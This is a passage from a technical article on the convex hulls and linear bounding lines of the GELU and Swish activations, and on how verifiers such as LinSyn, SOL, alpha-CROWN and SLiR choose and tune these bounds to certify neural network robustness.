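When zero is outside the interval, the chord can lie below the curve. GELU rises above its chord by up to 0.075 on [−5, −1.2], near x = −2.52, and by up to 0.12 on [1, 10], near x = 2.84. The second example is easy to overlook because it is far from the dip and GELU increases on the whole interval. The curve first rises with a slope greater than 1, then levels off towards the line y = x, so it bulges upwards. In both examples the chord is the lower envelope, and using it as an upper line would exclude every point of the graph except the two ends.

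### Intervals with one inflection or none

The theorem covers only intervals that contain both inflection points. The table gives the hull for every position of the interval, for GELU and for Swish with β > 0.

| Position of [l, u] | Lower envelope | Upper envelope |
|---|---|---|
| u ≤ a, or l ≥ b | chord | curve |
| a ≤ l and u ≤ b | curve | chord |
| l < a < u ≤ b | line from the left end, then curve; or chord | curve, then line to the right end; or chord |
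| a ≤ l < b < u | curve, then line to the right end; or chord | line from the left end, then curve; or chord |
| l < a and b < u | line, curve, line | chord |

In the first two rows, the curve bends in only one direction, so one envelope is the curve itself and the other is the chord. The intervals in the third and fourth rows contain one inflection point. The string picture still applies to them, but if the tangent point falls outside the interval, the envelope is the chord.

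A program can test whether a tie point exists before searching for it. If the interval contains one inflection point, one end lies in the convex part and the other in a concave part. The lower envelope has a tie point in the interval if the tangent at the convex end passes below the graph at the opposite end. Otherwise, it is the chord. The upper envelope has a tie point if the tangent at the concave end passes above the graph at the opposite end. Otherwise, it is also the chord.

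On [−5, −1.2], the convex end is −1.2. The tangent there has slope −0.118 and reaches a height of 0.310 at x = −5, which is above the graph, so the lower envelope is the chord. The tangent at −5 is almost flat and passes above the right end of the graph, so the upper envelope has a tie point. The upper envelope follows the curve from −5 to this point, which bisection puts at about −1.53, and then runs straight to the right end with slope −0.126. On [1, 10], the same tests give the chord as the lower envelope and an upper tie point at about 1.66.

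Wilhelm and colleagues also give formulas for one inflection, but these assume that a tie point exists and do not mention the chord as a fallback. Schweidtmann and Mitsos include this fallback for tanh by clipping the tie point to the interval. If the tie point would lie beyond the end, they use the end itself, and the line becomes the chord. Clipping is not enough for GELU because sometimes there is no tie point. On [−1, 2], for example, the upper envelope is the chord, and no tangent to the right-hand concave part, even beyond x = 2, passes through the left end of the graph. A solver that looks for the tie point before clipping therefore cannot converge. The tangent test avoids this problem because it does not require the search.

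*Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026), a paper on networks that compute on encrypted data, is a useful check on the table. It sorts the intervals for GELU into similar cases to choose straight-line bounds for a verifier. The chord is the lower bound on some intervals that contain one inflection point and the upper bound on others.

### GELU on [−3, 2]

This interval contains both inflection points of GELU. Since f(−3) ≈ −0.0040 and f(2) ≈ 1.9545, the chord has slope 1.9585/5 ≈ 0.3917.

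Bisection for the left tie point starts with the bracket [−1.414, −0.752]. At the midpoint, −1.083, the overshoot is 0.047, so the tie point is further right. At the next midpoint, −0.917, the overshoot is −0.034, so the tie point is further left. Further bisection gives t₁ ≈ −0.9762, where the slope is −0.0773. The right tie point is t₂ ≈ 1.1808, where the slope is 1.1158.

With the numbers rounded outwards so that the bounds stay sound, the hull consists of all points (x, h) with

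h ≤ 0.392x + 1.172  on all of [−3, 2]

h ≥ −0.0041 − 0.0774(x + 3)  for x up to t₁

h ≥ GELU(x)  between t₁ and t₂

h ≥ 1.954 + 1.116(x − 2)  from t₂ onwards

The straight pieces of the exact lower envelope lie at most 0.036 below the curve on the left, near x = −2.07, and less than 0.005 below it on the right. Nearly all of the hull's area lies between the curve and the chord, and any convex enclosure of the curve must include that area.

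The SiLU has a different hull on the same interval because its right inflection point, 2.3994, is outside the interval. Its lower envelope is a line from −3 to about −2.148 and then the curve itself to 2. Its upper envelope is again the chord, with slope 0.381.

### What generic relaxations lose

Before these envelopes were available, an optimiser could still obtain convex lower bounds and concave upper bounds by applying McCormick's rules for sums, products and compositions of functions to the formula for GELU. These rules do not require analysing the activation as a whole, but Schweidtmann and Mitsos note that the resulting McCormick relaxations are not envelopes in general.

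The product rule shows where the loss comes from. Let p and q be two factors with upper limits P and Q. Then (P − p)(Q − q) ≥ 0, which rearranges to

pq ≥ Pq + Qp − PQ

For GELU on [−3, 2], p is x with P = 2, and q is Φ(x) with Q = Φ(2) ≈ 0.977. At x = 0, the first factor is 0 and the convex lower envelope of Φ over the interval is 0.430, so the rule gives a lower bound of 2 × 0.430 − 2 × 0.977 ≈ −1.09. A second version of the rule, which uses the lower limits of the factors, gives a weaker bound of −1.89. The lower envelope of GELU at x = 0 is exactly 0.

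The corresponding upper bound is 1.26, compared with 1.17 for the chord, so nearly all of the loss is on the lower side. The loss again comes from the dependency problem.

As with plain intervals, the choice of formula matters. Schweidtmann and Mitsos compared four algebraically equivalent formulas for tanh by minimising the output of a trained network with 47 hidden neurons. Their solver took 23 seconds with (e²ˣ − 1)/(e²ˣ + 1), 0.73 seconds with 1 − 2/(e²ˣ + 1), in which x occurs only once, and 0.44 seconds with the envelopes. On a small network that models a fermentation process, the first formula took almost four hours and the envelopes took 0.11 seconds. For tanh, a well-chosen formula gives most of the speedup that the envelopes give. No comparable formula is known for GELU or the SiLU, so the envelopes matter more for them.

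### Evidence from global optimisation

Wilhelm and colleagues measured how much computation the envelopes require and how much they help. They applied them to global optimisation, where a solver must find a network's lowest output and prove that no input gives a lower one. This is nearly the same task as verification.

On [−3, 3], computing both envelopes of the SiLU and their slopes at one point took 1.41 microseconds, about 7.5 times as long as the 0.189 microseconds for the McCormick relaxation. For GELU, the envelopes took 249 microseconds and the McCormick relaxation took 135, a ratio of about 1.8. Wilhelm and colleagues attribute the extra time to the search for the tie points.

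They then tested how quickly the bounds tighten as the input range shrinks. The test networks had two hidden layers of ten neurons, with weights and biases drawn at random between 0 and 1. The input range was [−δ, δ], with δ falling from 0.1 to 0.0001. For most activations, the gap between the lower and upper bounds shrank quadratically, so a range ten times narrower gave a gap about a hundred times smaller. Solvers that split the input range into small boxes need quadratic convergence, because slower convergence leaves them processing large numbers of boxes near the minimum. The envelopes were tighter than the McCormick relaxations throughout.

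However, this test uses only the simpler rows of the case table and does not exercise the theorem. The networks have no negative weights or biases, and their inputs are at least −0.1, so every weighted sum stays above −0.5 and no neuron's interval reaches the left inflection point of GELU or SiLU.

The main benchmark is more demanding, with 100 random networks that each have 2 to 5 inputs, 1 to 4 hidden layers and 2 to 5 neurons per layer. The weights, biases and inputs all lie between −1 and 1. The task was to minimise the sum of the outputs within 15 minutes. Wilhelm and colleagues ran their own solver, EAGO, with both kinds of relaxation, and compared it with the commercial solver BARON and the open-source solver SCIP. The times below are shifted geometric means, which give very long runs less weight than an ordinary average.

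| Solver | SiLU: solved | SiLU: mean time | GELU: solved | GELU: mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAGO, envelopes | 91 | 5.04 s | 76 | 19.62 s |
| EAGO, McCormick | 78 | 36.77 s | 59 | 82.69 s |
| BARON | 87 | 9.58 s | not supported | not supported |
| SCIP | 64 | 43.11 s | not supported | not supported |

The two EAGO rows are the cleanest comparison because only the relaxation differs. For the SiLU, the envelopes took 7.5 times as long to evaluate as the McCormick relaxations, but they made the solver about 7 times as fast overall because it examined far fewer boxes. For GELU, the solver was about 4 times as fast. On the GELU problems that EAGO could not finish, the average relative gap between the best value found and the proved bound was 0.95 with the envelopes and 33 with the McCormick relaxations.

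The comparison with BARON is less clear-cut, because BARON was faster on networks with softplus, a smooth convex activation. Wilhelm and colleagues suspect that BARON recognises convexity automatically. The networks were also untrained and had at most 20 hidden neurons. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that the envelopes help an optimiser that can use curved bounds, but little evidence of how they would perform on networks with thousands of neurons.

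On some of the sigmoid and softplus networks, the solvers reported that no feasible input exists, which cannot be right because the only constraint is that the inputs lie in a box. Wilhelm and colleagues attribute these false answers to rounding errors in the straight-line bounds that the solvers derive from the relaxations. This matters for verification because a program can compute an unsound bound even when the envelope is mathematically correct.

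### Is there an optimal relaxation?

*Beyond ReLU*, the online guide that called endpoint bounds "overly loose", also claims that no proven-optimal linear relaxation exists for GELU or Swish and that all methods are heuristic. It adds that computing the convex hulls of general non-convex functions is NP-hard.

The claim is wrong for the convex hull. The hull is provably the tightest convex relaxation of a single neuron, and the theorem and case table give it for every interval. NP-hardness is not an obstacle because it concerns functions of many variables, while an activation has only one and its hull takes at most two bisections. The guide's statement that single-neuron bounds for sigmoid and tanh can improve without any theoretical limit is also wrong. Salman and colleagues showed that the hull is the limit for any convex relaxation of those functions too.

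Read literally, however, the claim is about linear relaxations, not hulls. It is still wrong for the upper bound whenever l ≤ 0 ≤ u. Every sound upper line must be at least as high as the graph at both endpoints, so it cannot pass below the chord anywhere on the interval. The chord is the tightest upper line at every point of the interval.

No single lower line is best everywhere. The lower envelope of GELU on [−3, 2] contains a curved piece, and the tangent at each point on that piece is the highest sound lower line there but is lower than others elsewhere. ReLU has no single best lower line either, because its lower envelope has two edges. The guide nevertheless calls ReLU's relaxation optimal, because it considers the whole triangle for ReLU but a pair of lines for GELU.

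The reason for accepting this loss is speed. According to Kern and colleagues, using exactly two lines per activation lets a verifier replace a general linear-programming solver with backward propagation, which is much faster and, under mild conditions, gives the same bounds on the two-line problem. This method can't use a curved boundary or additional tangents, although enough tangents could approximate the hull as closely as desired.

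For GELU on [−3, 2], the area between two bounding lines depends only on their heights at the midpoint, −0.5, so the pair with the smallest area is the chord and the tangent at −0.5. This pair encloses an area of 5.65, compared with 3.40 for the hull and 10.62 for the rectangle that the adaptive interval rule gives.

A small area does not guarantee a good bound on the network's output either, as Kern and colleagues stress. Suppose a verifier needs a lower bound on h = GELU(x). The horizontal tangent at the minimum gives −0.170, which is exact, while the tangent at −0.5 falls to −0.486 at x = −3. If the verifier needs a lower bound on h − x instead, the tangent with slope 1, which touches the curve at x ≈ 0.752, gives −0.170, again exact, while the tangent at −0.5 gives only −1.82. The hull gives both exact bounds, but no single lower line does, because one bound requires slope 0 and the other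 slope 1.

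## How can a single pair of lines be found for any activation?

A fast verifier has to choose a neuron's lower line before it has information about how the rest of the network will use that neuron. The usual rule is to pick the two sound lines with the smallest area between them. For GELU and Swish, this pair follows directly from the convex hull. Three published methods find nearly the same pair by sampling, and they also work on activations whose hull nobody has derived.

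### Why the choice is made neuron by neuron

Backward propagation is fast because it uses only two lines per neuron, one lower and one upper. If every neuron had two lower lines, the program would have to pick one, or a mixture of the two, each time it needed a lower line. A network with 2,608 neurons, the size of a small image classifier in the experiments below, could have 2²⁶⁰⁸ combinations of lower lines.

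The best lines give the tightest bound on the network's output. In *LinSyn* (2022), Paulsen and Wang rejected this measure as impractical because it involves every neuron in the network. They instead minimized the area between the lines at each neuron, because earlier work had found this to be a good heuristic.

### The midpoint determines the area

The area under a straight line px + q over [l, u] is the width of the interval times the line's height at the midpoint c = (l + u)/2. The area between an upper line U and a lower line L is therefore

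area = (u − l)·(U(c) − L(c))

The two lines can therefore be chosen separately. The best lower line is the sound one that is highest at c, and the best upper line is the sound one that is lowest at c. The lower envelope's height at c is the greatest that any sound lower line can reach there, so a sound lower line is optimal exactly when it meets the envelope at c. Biktairov and Deshmukh prove this in *SOL* (2023) for functions of any number of inputs, with the region's centre of mass in place of the midpoint.

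The result also explains CROWN's rule for ReLU. If u > |l|, the midpoint is positive and the envelope there is the line h = z. If u < |l|, the midpoint is negative and the envelope there is the line h = 0. If u = |l|, the midpoint is at the corner and every slope between 0 and 1 gives the same area.

For GELU on [−3, 2], the best lower line is the tangent at the midpoint, −0.5, which is roughly 0.1325x − 0.0880. A program should round the constant down to −0.0881, because −0.0880 puts the line about 0.00002 above the curve. The chord's height at the midpoint is 0.9752, so the area between the chord and a lower line is 5 × (0.9752 − y), where y is the lower line's height at the midpoint. The table compares the tangent with three other sound lower lines.

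| Lower line | Height at −0.5 | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Tangent at −0.5 | −0.154 | 5.65 |
| Horizontal line at the minimum | −0.170 | 5.73 |
| x/2 | −0.250 | 6.13 |
| Tangent with slope 1 | −0.670 | 8.23 |

The horizontal line costs only 1.4 per cent more area than the best one, so the criterion barely distinguishes between them.

The tangent at the midpoint can be unsound. On [−3, 0.5], the tangent at the midpoint, −1.25, reaches 0.083 at x = −3, which is above the graph. The lower envelope at −1.25 is the straight piece from the left end to the tie point −0.976, so the best lower line is the tangent at the tie point. In general, if the envelope has tie points, the program clips the midpoint to the curved piece and takes the tangent there. If the envelope is the chord, the best line is the chord.

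### LinSyn: fit, shift, check

Before LinSyn, a verifier without a hand-written rule for an activation could still break its formula into elementary operations. AutoLiRPA, a software library that propagates linear bounds through networks, does this. For Swish on [−1.5, 5.5], it first bounds the sigmoid by two lines and then bounds the product of x and the sigmoid. Paulsen and Wang report the result as

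−0.15x − 0.495 ≤ Swish(x) ≤ 0.825x + 0.96

The upper line is almost the chord, but the dependency problem again makes the lower line loose. At the midpoint, x = 2, the lower line is at −0.795, while the lower envelope is at about 1.756. The two lines enclose an area of about 23.8, four times the minimum of 5.9.

LinSyn treats the activation as a whole. It evaluates the function at evenly spaced points, then uses linear programming to find the line that is on the correct side of every sample and leaves the least area between itself and the function. Linear programming works here because the area is linear in the line's two coefficients.

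Suppose we want a lower line for GELU on [−3, 2] and sample the six whole numbers from −3 to 2. The linear program returns 0.1587x, the line through the samples at −1 and 0. This line is unsound because GELU dips below it between those two samples, by as much as 0.0755 near x = −0.46. Lowering the line by that amount gives the sound line 0.1587x − 0.0755. Together with the chord, it encloses an area within 0.003 of the minimum. Six samples are enough here because a small error in the slope adds very little area once the line touches the curve again.

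LinSyn has to find the size of the shift without any information about the curve's shape. It runs a local optimiser from the most promising sample to estimate the largest violation, then adds a small safety margin. The estimate is usually accurate to about 10⁻⁸, but a local optimiser can miss the worst point, so this step doesn't prove that the shift is large enough.

The proof comes from dReal, a solver that searches for a point where the line is on the wrong side of the curve. It bounds the difference between line and curve with interval arithmetic, splitting the interval into smaller pieces where the bounds are too loose. If dReal rules out a violation on every piece, the line is sound. If it reports a possible violation, LinSyn moves the line by another 10⁻⁶ and tries again. The reported violation may be a false alarm, since dReal works with a small tolerance.

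LinSyn does not guarantee how close its lines are to the optimum. Paulsen and Wang report that it takes less than a hundredth of a second to find each pair of lines. That is fast for one neuron, but the verifier has to repeat the computation for every neuron and every input image.

They also tried minimising the area between the line and the activation, instead of the area under the line, and describe the results as almost identical. In exact arithmetic the results must be equally good, because the two areas differ by the same amount for every line.

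### Example-guided synthesis: do the work in advance

The second method does the computationally heavy steps only once for each activation. In *Example Guided Synthesis of Linear Approximations for Neural Network Verification*, Paulsen and Wang (2022) build a function that takes l and u and returns the coefficients of the lines. They treat each interval as a point in a plane, with l on one axis and u on the other, and cover the range from −10 to 10 on each axis with square cells of side 0.25. That makes 6,400 cells, though nearly half contain no valid interval because u would be smaller than l.

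The program gives each cell one of two templates, the chord or a tangent. To choose, it samples intervals from the cell and looks for points where the chord fails as a bound. If it finds none for more than half of the intervals, it uses the chord. Otherwise it uses a tangent and learns a rule for choosing the tangent point. To do this, it generates examples of good tangent points with the same sampling and linear programming as LinSyn, fits a linear regression and a small neural network to them, and keeps the more accurate model.

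A fitted rule can be wrong, so a solver again ensures soundness. IbexOpt, a global optimiser based on interval arithmetic, bounds the largest violation over all intervals in the cell and all inputs in those intervals. The program then shifts every line from that cell by this bound. The proof requires intervals to be at least 0.01 wide, because the formula for the chord's slope divides by u − l. A program can widen shorter intervals before it looks them up.

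For GELU and Swish, the two templates can in principle give the optimal lines, because the case table for the convex hull shows that the minimum-area line is always either the chord or a tangent. The actual lines are looser because the fitted tangent point has errors and because every interval in a cell is shifted by the amount the worst one needs. There is no bound on how far the result is from the optimum.

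The preparation took about 13 hours of processor time (47,721 seconds) for GELU and about 6 hours for Swish. More than 90 per cent of that time was spent on the soundness check. After this preparation, the tool needs only a rounding step and a dictionary lookup to find a neuron's template. Because of the scaling rule for β, the lines precomputed for the SiLU also work for Swish with any β > 0. Outside the range from −10 to 10, the tool uses dReal's interval bounds instead.

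### SOL: a guarantee from the steepness of the curve

SOL replaces the solver with a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that the function's output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. For a smooth activation, L can be the largest absolute slope, which is about 1.129 for GELU.

The method divides the interval into cells and samples the function at the centre of each. It then finds the upper line that is lowest at the interval's midpoint c while staying on or above every sample. Biktairov and Deshmukh find this line by bisecting on its height at c. For any guessed height, each sample to the left of c gives an upper limit on the slope and each sample to the right gives a lower limit, so the guess is feasible if some slope satisfies all the limits. Lower lines are found the same way after flipping the function's sign. On test problems with 500 samples, bisection was faster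 than the general linear-programming solvers they tried.

The next step is to check the points between samples. Within a distance δ of a sample, the curve can rise by at most Lδ, and the line can fall by at most Lδ because its slope is also bounded by L. So if the line is at least 2Lδ above the curve at the sample, it is above the curve throughout the cell. For GELU with δ = 0.1, 2Lδ is 0.226.

Near the point where the line touches the curve, no such gap exists. There SOL uses a second test, which also takes into account how quickly the slope can change. If a is the slope of the line and L₂ bounds the absolute second derivative, a sufficient gap at the sample x′ is

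|f′(x′) − a|·δ + ½L₂δ²

For GELU, L₂ is f″(0) ≈ 0.798. When the line and the curve have the same slope at the sample, a gap of 0.004 instead of 0.226 is enough for δ = 0.1. SOL halves each cell that would need too large a shift, solves the problem again with the new samples, and repeats until a small upward shift makes the whole line sound.

The resulting line is provably close to optimal. Before the shift, it is no higher at c than the best sound line, because it only has to satisfy the constraints at the samples, and after the shift it is no lower, because it is then sound itself. The excess area is therefore at most the shift times the width of the interval, and the user can set this limit, ε, in advance.

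SOL's worst-case running time grows with 1/ε², but Biktairov and Deshmukh measured growth close to the square of log(1/ε). They drew 1,000 random intervals within [−3, 3] for each of GELU, Swish and LogLog, a sigmoid-like activation. With ε = 10⁻⁵, SOL's lines were on average ten times closer to the optimum than LinSyn's, and SOL took a third of the time. SOL has to refine every cell when the function is itself a straight line, because the bound touches it everywhere. GELU is nearly straight for large positive inputs, where it approaches y = x, but the test intervals did not extend that far.

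### Certification results in the original papers

All three papers report tests of their lines in AutoLiRPA on networks for two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR (small colour photographs). The MNIST networks have 2,608 neurons and the CIFAR networks 5,376. For each network, the researchers took 100 random test images and discarded those that the network misclassified. They then tried to prove that no change of up to 8/255 per pixel for MNIST, or 1/255 for CIFAR, alters the predicted class. The table gives the total time and the share of the remaining images that each method certified.

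| Method | GELU, MNIST | Swish, MNIST | GELU, CIFAR | Swish, CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoLiRPA, decomposition (LinSyn paper) | 1%, 359 s | 34%, 15 s | 0%, 1,217 s | 3%, 69 s |
| LinSyn (its own paper) | 72%, 814 s | 76%, 796 s | 31%, 1,163 s | 35%, 1,077 s |
| Example-guided synthesis | 70%, 289 s | 74%, 195 s | 29%, 419 s | 35%, 300 s |
| LinSyn (rerun for the SOL paper) | 72%, 430 s | 76%, 410 s | 31%, 580 s | 35%, 550 s |
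| SOL, ε = 0.001 | 73%, 100 s | 76%, 100 s | 31%, 150 s | 37%, 150 s |

The results differ most between methods that decompose the activation and those that bound it as a whole. On the MNIST network with GELU, bounding it as a whole raised the certified share from 1 per cent to at least 70 per cent. Paulsen and Wang also found that LinSyn's output intervals were often two to five times narrower than AutoLiRPA's.

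The differences among the three newer methods are small. Each network was tested on at most 100 images, so a gap of one or two percentage points is one or two images. Their running times differ more, but only the last two rows come from the same set of experiments. Paulsen and Wang caution against comparing the speed of example-guided synthesis with AutoLiRPA's, since only AutoLiRPA's code was written to run in parallel. The perturbations were also small. Biktairov and Deshmukh tried 2/255 and 4/255 on the CIFAR networks, but the certification rates were too low for a useful analysis.

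In their most informative experiment, they tightened SOL's tolerance ε from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷. This narrowed the intervals for the network's outputs by less than 1 per cent and left the certified shares for GELU and Swish unchanged, while the running time on these networks more than doubled. By this point the lines were as good as the area criterion could make them, but more than a quarter of the MNIST images with GELU still had no certificate.

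### Is any of this necessary when the hull is known?

GELU and Swish probably don't need a general method for finding the lines. Biktairov and Deshmukh described networks with these activations as effectively uncertifiable because robustness certifiers did not support suitable bounds, but Wilhelm and colleagues had published the envelopes of both functions the year before. Those envelopes and Biktairov and Deshmukh's midpoint theorem give the minimum-area lines directly, with the chord used where no tie point exists. The calculation needs at most one bisection per line and no linear program, external solver or table of cells.

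The better argument for the general methods is that new activations keep appearing, and working out a hull for each one takes time and expertise. Kern and colleagues count 1,340 lines of code for the activation relaxations in α-CROWN, a leading verifier, and 154 for the same activations in their own general method. Example-guided synthesis also handled Mish, x·tanh(ln(1 + eˣ)), and raised the certified share on an MNIST network from 0 to 28 per cent. On AtanSq, arctan(x)² − x, it certified 16 per cent, while AutoLiRPA could not handle the function because it had no rule for the arctangent.

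LinSyn and SOL also apply to functions of several inputs, which the case table does not handle. LSTMs, networks that process sequences, multiply a sigmoid of one quantity by the tanh of another. On an LSTM that classifies film reviews, LinSyn certified 91 per cent of the inputs and AutoLiRPA 93 per cent. AutoLiRPA's decomposition works well here because the two factors depend on different variables, so bounding them separately loses no dependency between them. This supports Paulsen and Wang's explanation of why decomposition does so badly on Swish.

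A solver can also catch errors in hand-derived rules. Published derivations for GELU and Swish contain gaps, such as the missing chord fallback, and a check like IbexOpt's could test a rule on a whole range of intervals at once.

The general methods still depend on what the user supplies. SOL is sound only if the Lipschitz constant is large enough, and reusing ReLU's value of 1 for GELU would void the guarantee. LinSyn proves that its lines bound the formula it is given. Paulsen and Wang's experiments used the tanh approximation to GELU, so their results do not automatically apply to a network that computes the exact function.

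A more serious limitation is that all three methods minimise the area at each neuron. König, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks*, instead judged the lines by the bound they produce on the network's output. For activations such as sigmoid and tanh, they tuned only two numbers, which control the search for tangent points at every neuron, and improved the average lower bound on the output by 25 per cent over the previous state of the art. Kern and colleagues point out that doing the same with LinSyn or SOL would take a lot of computation, because these methods have to establish soundness again each time the slope of a line changes.

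## How are the lines tuned to the property being proved?

Verifiers tune the lines by adjusting their slopes in small steps to improve the bound on the network's output. This is only safe if every line they try is sound. For GELU and Swish, a verifier can ensure this either by sliding the contact point of a tangent within limits set by the convex hull, or by picking any slope and computing how far the line has to shift.

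### A larger area can give a better bound

Suppose x lies in [−3, 2] and a verifier needs a lower bound on GELU(x) − x/2. This expression is GELU's even part, so its true minimum is 0, at x = 0.

The lower line that encloses the least area with the chord above it is the tangent at −0.5, which is about 0.1325x − 0.0880. Subtracting x/2 leaves −0.3675x − 0.0880, which has a minimum of about −0.82 at x = 2. The tangent at 0 is the line x/2, so the same subtraction leaves exactly 0. This tangent encloses about 8 per cent more area than the tangent at −0.5, but its bound is exact.

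A verifier can find the better line by following the gradient of the bound. The tangent to GELU at a point t crosses the vertical axis at f(t) − t·f′(t), which simplifies to −t²φ(t). If s is the slope f′(t), the tangent is

h ≥ s·x − t²φ(t)

As long as s is below ½, the lowest point of the tangent minus x/2 is at x = 2, so the bound is

2(s − ½) − t²φ(t)

When s increases, the first term grows at rate 2 and the intercept changes at rate −t, so the gradient is 2 − t. At t = −0.5 the gradient is 2.5, so a steeper line improves the bound. A step of 0.1 times the gradient raises the slope from 0.1325 to 0.3825 and the bound from −0.82 to −0.24.

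Another step of the same kind overshoots. The slope becomes 0.597, the lowest point jumps to x = −3, and the bound drops to −0.30. The gradient there is about −3.12, so the next step moves the slope back towards ½. Smaller steps would settle near ½. Every tangent along the way is sound, so the program can stop at any time and keep the best bound it has found.

### Slope optimisation in α-CROWN

The best-known method of this kind is α-CROWN, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, introduced for ReLU networks. CROWN sets the slope α of a ReLU neuron's lower line, h ≥ αz, to 0 or 1 by a fixed rule. α-CROWN gives every neuron whose interval has zero in its interior its own α between 0 and 1, and searches for the values that make the output bound tightest:

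lower bound = max over α of (min over x of L(x, α))

Here L(x, α) is the linear function of the network's input that backward propagation produces. The minimum over x has a closed form when the inputs lie in a box, so only the maximum over α needs a search. (Anyone implementing this from the paper should note that its formula has a minimum over α where a maximum is needed, and the reverse for the upper bound.)

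*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), which applies verification to networks that encode data for transmission, sets out the whole loop. The program first gets an interval for each layer from interval propagation. Each iteration then goes through the layers in order, draws the lines with the current slopes and computes new bounds. At the end of the iteration, it updates the slopes:

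α ← clip(α + η · gradient of the lower bound, 0, 1)

The step size is η, and clipping moves any slope outside [0, 1] to the nearer endpoint. Tuning for T iterations takes T full backward passes.

Only the slopes need tuning because the best intercept follows from the slope. *Fastened CROWN* (2019), which used gradients to search for bounding lines before α-CROWN did, proves this for CROWN's bounds. If the slopes stay fixed, lowering an upper line or raising a lower line never makes the output bound worse, as long as the lines remain sound.

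In the ReLU network with two hidden neurons, the lower line h₂ ≥ αz₂ gives an upper bound on the output of 4 − 4α for α up to ½ and 2 for larger α. Tuning α by following the gradient from α = 0 lowers the bound from 4 to 2. No α gives a bound below 2, although the true maximum is 0.

Xu and colleagues point out, following Salman and colleagues, that this limit, reached with the best slopes, equals the bound from linear programming with ReLU's full triangles, if both methods use the same input interval for each neuron. So tuning recovers the tightness a verifier loses by using one lower line per neuron instead of two.

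In deeper networks, Xu and colleagues' α-CROWN can give even tighter bounds than linear programming. A linear program keeps the neurons' intervals fixed and optimises only the output bound. α-CROWN can also tune slopes to narrow the intervals of inner neurons, which makes the triangles in later layers tighter.

### A movable tangent for GELU

The lower line for ReLU has intercept 0 whatever its slope, but for GELU the intercept has to change with the slope. Shi and colleagues added a GELU relaxation to α,β-CROWN that tunes the point where the tangent touches the curve. The program computes the slope and intercept from that point, so it never has to solve for a point where the curve has a given slope.

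When zero lies strictly inside the interval, the upper line is the chord. The lower line is the tangent at a point t that can move anywhere between the two tie points. The program finds the tie points by binary search. If one end of the interval lies in the convex part of the curve, that end replaces the tie point.

Shi and colleagues state without proof that all these tangents are sound. Their soundness follows from the convex hull, because a line tangent to the curve between the tie points is also tangent to the convex lower envelope.

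Moving the contact point varies the slope of GELU's lower line over about the same range as ReLU's, which is 0 to 1. GELU's slope is 0 at −0.7518 and 1 at 0.7518. On any interval that contains both points, the left tie point is to the left of −0.7518 and the right tie point is to the right of 0.7518, so the lower line can have any slope from 0 to 1, plus a little more at each end. On [−3, 2], for example, the slopes run from −0.077 to 1.116. The same holds for the SiLU with ±1.2785 in place of ±0.7518.

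When l ≤ 0 ≤ u, the upper line needs no tuning, because the chord is the tightest sound upper line at every point of the interval. Replacing it with any other sound line can only loosen the output bound, whatever the weights in the rest of the network. Tuning earlier layers can still improve the chord by narrowing [l, u].

To see the effect on a whole network, replace ReLU with GELU in the two-neuron example. The input intervals remain [−2, 2] and [−2, 4]. The chord for the first neuron is ½z₁ + 0.9545, so the bound on y = 2h₁ − h₂ is

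y ≤ z₁ + 1.909 − (s·z₂ − t²φ(t))

For the second neuron, the interval's midpoint is 1, but the right tie point is about 0.894, so the minimum-area line is the tangent at 0.894. Its slope is 1.053, and the resulting bound is y ≤ 2.23. Moving the contact point to 0 changes the lower line to ½z₂ and gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂) + 1.909 − ½(2x₁ + x₂ + 1) = ½x₂ + 1.409

Tuning the line lowers the upper bound on y to 1.909, so the verifier can prove y ≤ 2, which it cannot do with the minimum-area line.

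If the interval lies on one side of zero, GELU has at most one inflection point in it, and Shi and colleagues treat the function there like the S-shaped sigmoid and tanh. Zhang and colleagues had bounded sigmoid and tanh with chords and tangents, including tangents that pass through an endpoint of the graph. Shi and colleagues let the points of tangency move.

On such intervals, the upper line may also be tunable. On [1, 10], the lower line is the chord, but the upper line can touch the curve anywhere from about 1.66 to 10. On [0.5, 5], both lines can move. The identity f(x) = x + f(−x) extends these results to negative intervals.

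Searching for tie points is extra work that ReLU does not require. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* reports that GELU's relaxations take significantly more computation than ReLU's in AutoLiRPA, the library that implements α-CROWN.

### SLiR: choose a slope, compute the offset

The movable tangent depends on knowing where GELU bends and where its tie points are. SLiR (Shifting-based Linear Relaxations), the method of Kern and colleagues, needs much less information about the activation. It takes any slope m and computes the smallest offset that makes the line a sound upper bound:

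b(m) = max over x in [l, u] of (f(x) − m·x)

The upper line is then m·x + b(m). For a lower line, the maximum becomes a minimum.

For GELU on [−3, 2] with m = ½, f(x) − x/2 is the even part of f, which is smallest at 0 and largest at −3. The lower line is therefore x/2 and the upper line is x/2 + 1.496. Neither needs a separate soundness check, because each offset is defined to keep its line on the correct side of the curve across the interval.

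This is the main difference from LinSyn and SOL. The offset also works with gradient search, because when the maximum is reached at a single point x*, the offset's derivative with respect to m is −x*. The same rule gave the gradient of the tangent's intercept earlier.

The program must then compute the maximum of f(x) − m·x over [l, u] quickly. The maximum can only occur at l, at u or at a critical point, where the slope of the activation equals m. For the sigmoid, the critical points have a closed form. The slope is σ(1 − σ), so the program sets this equal to m, solves the quadratic for σ and inverts the sigmoid to find x. With m = 0.2, the solutions are σ ≈ 0.276 and σ ≈ 0.724, which correspond to x ≈ −0.96 and x ≈ 0.96. The program evaluates f(x) − m·x at l, at u and at whichever of these two points lie in the interval.

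HardSwish, a piecewise approximation to Swish that equals x(x + 3)/6 between −3 and 3, is even simpler. On that interval, the difference between HardSwish and a line of slope m has its only critical point at x = 3m − 3/2.

GELU and Swish have no such formula. For GELU, a verifier would have to solve Φ(x) + xφ(x) = m numerically to find where the slope is m. This is not difficult, since GELU has any given slope at no more than two points, but the verifier would have to do it for every neuron at every step. SLiR instead replaces the curve with straight pieces before tuning starts.

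### A piecewise linear envelope, built once

SLiR builds the replacement in two stages. It first approximates the activation by a chain of chords. Starting at the left end, it keeps doubling the length of the current piece until the error exceeds a tolerance (0.0001 by default). It then searches for the point where the error equals the tolerance and starts the next piece there. The error of a chord of width w is about |f″|w²/8, so GELU's pieces are about 0.03 wide near zero, and it takes roughly 80 pieces to cover [−3, 2].

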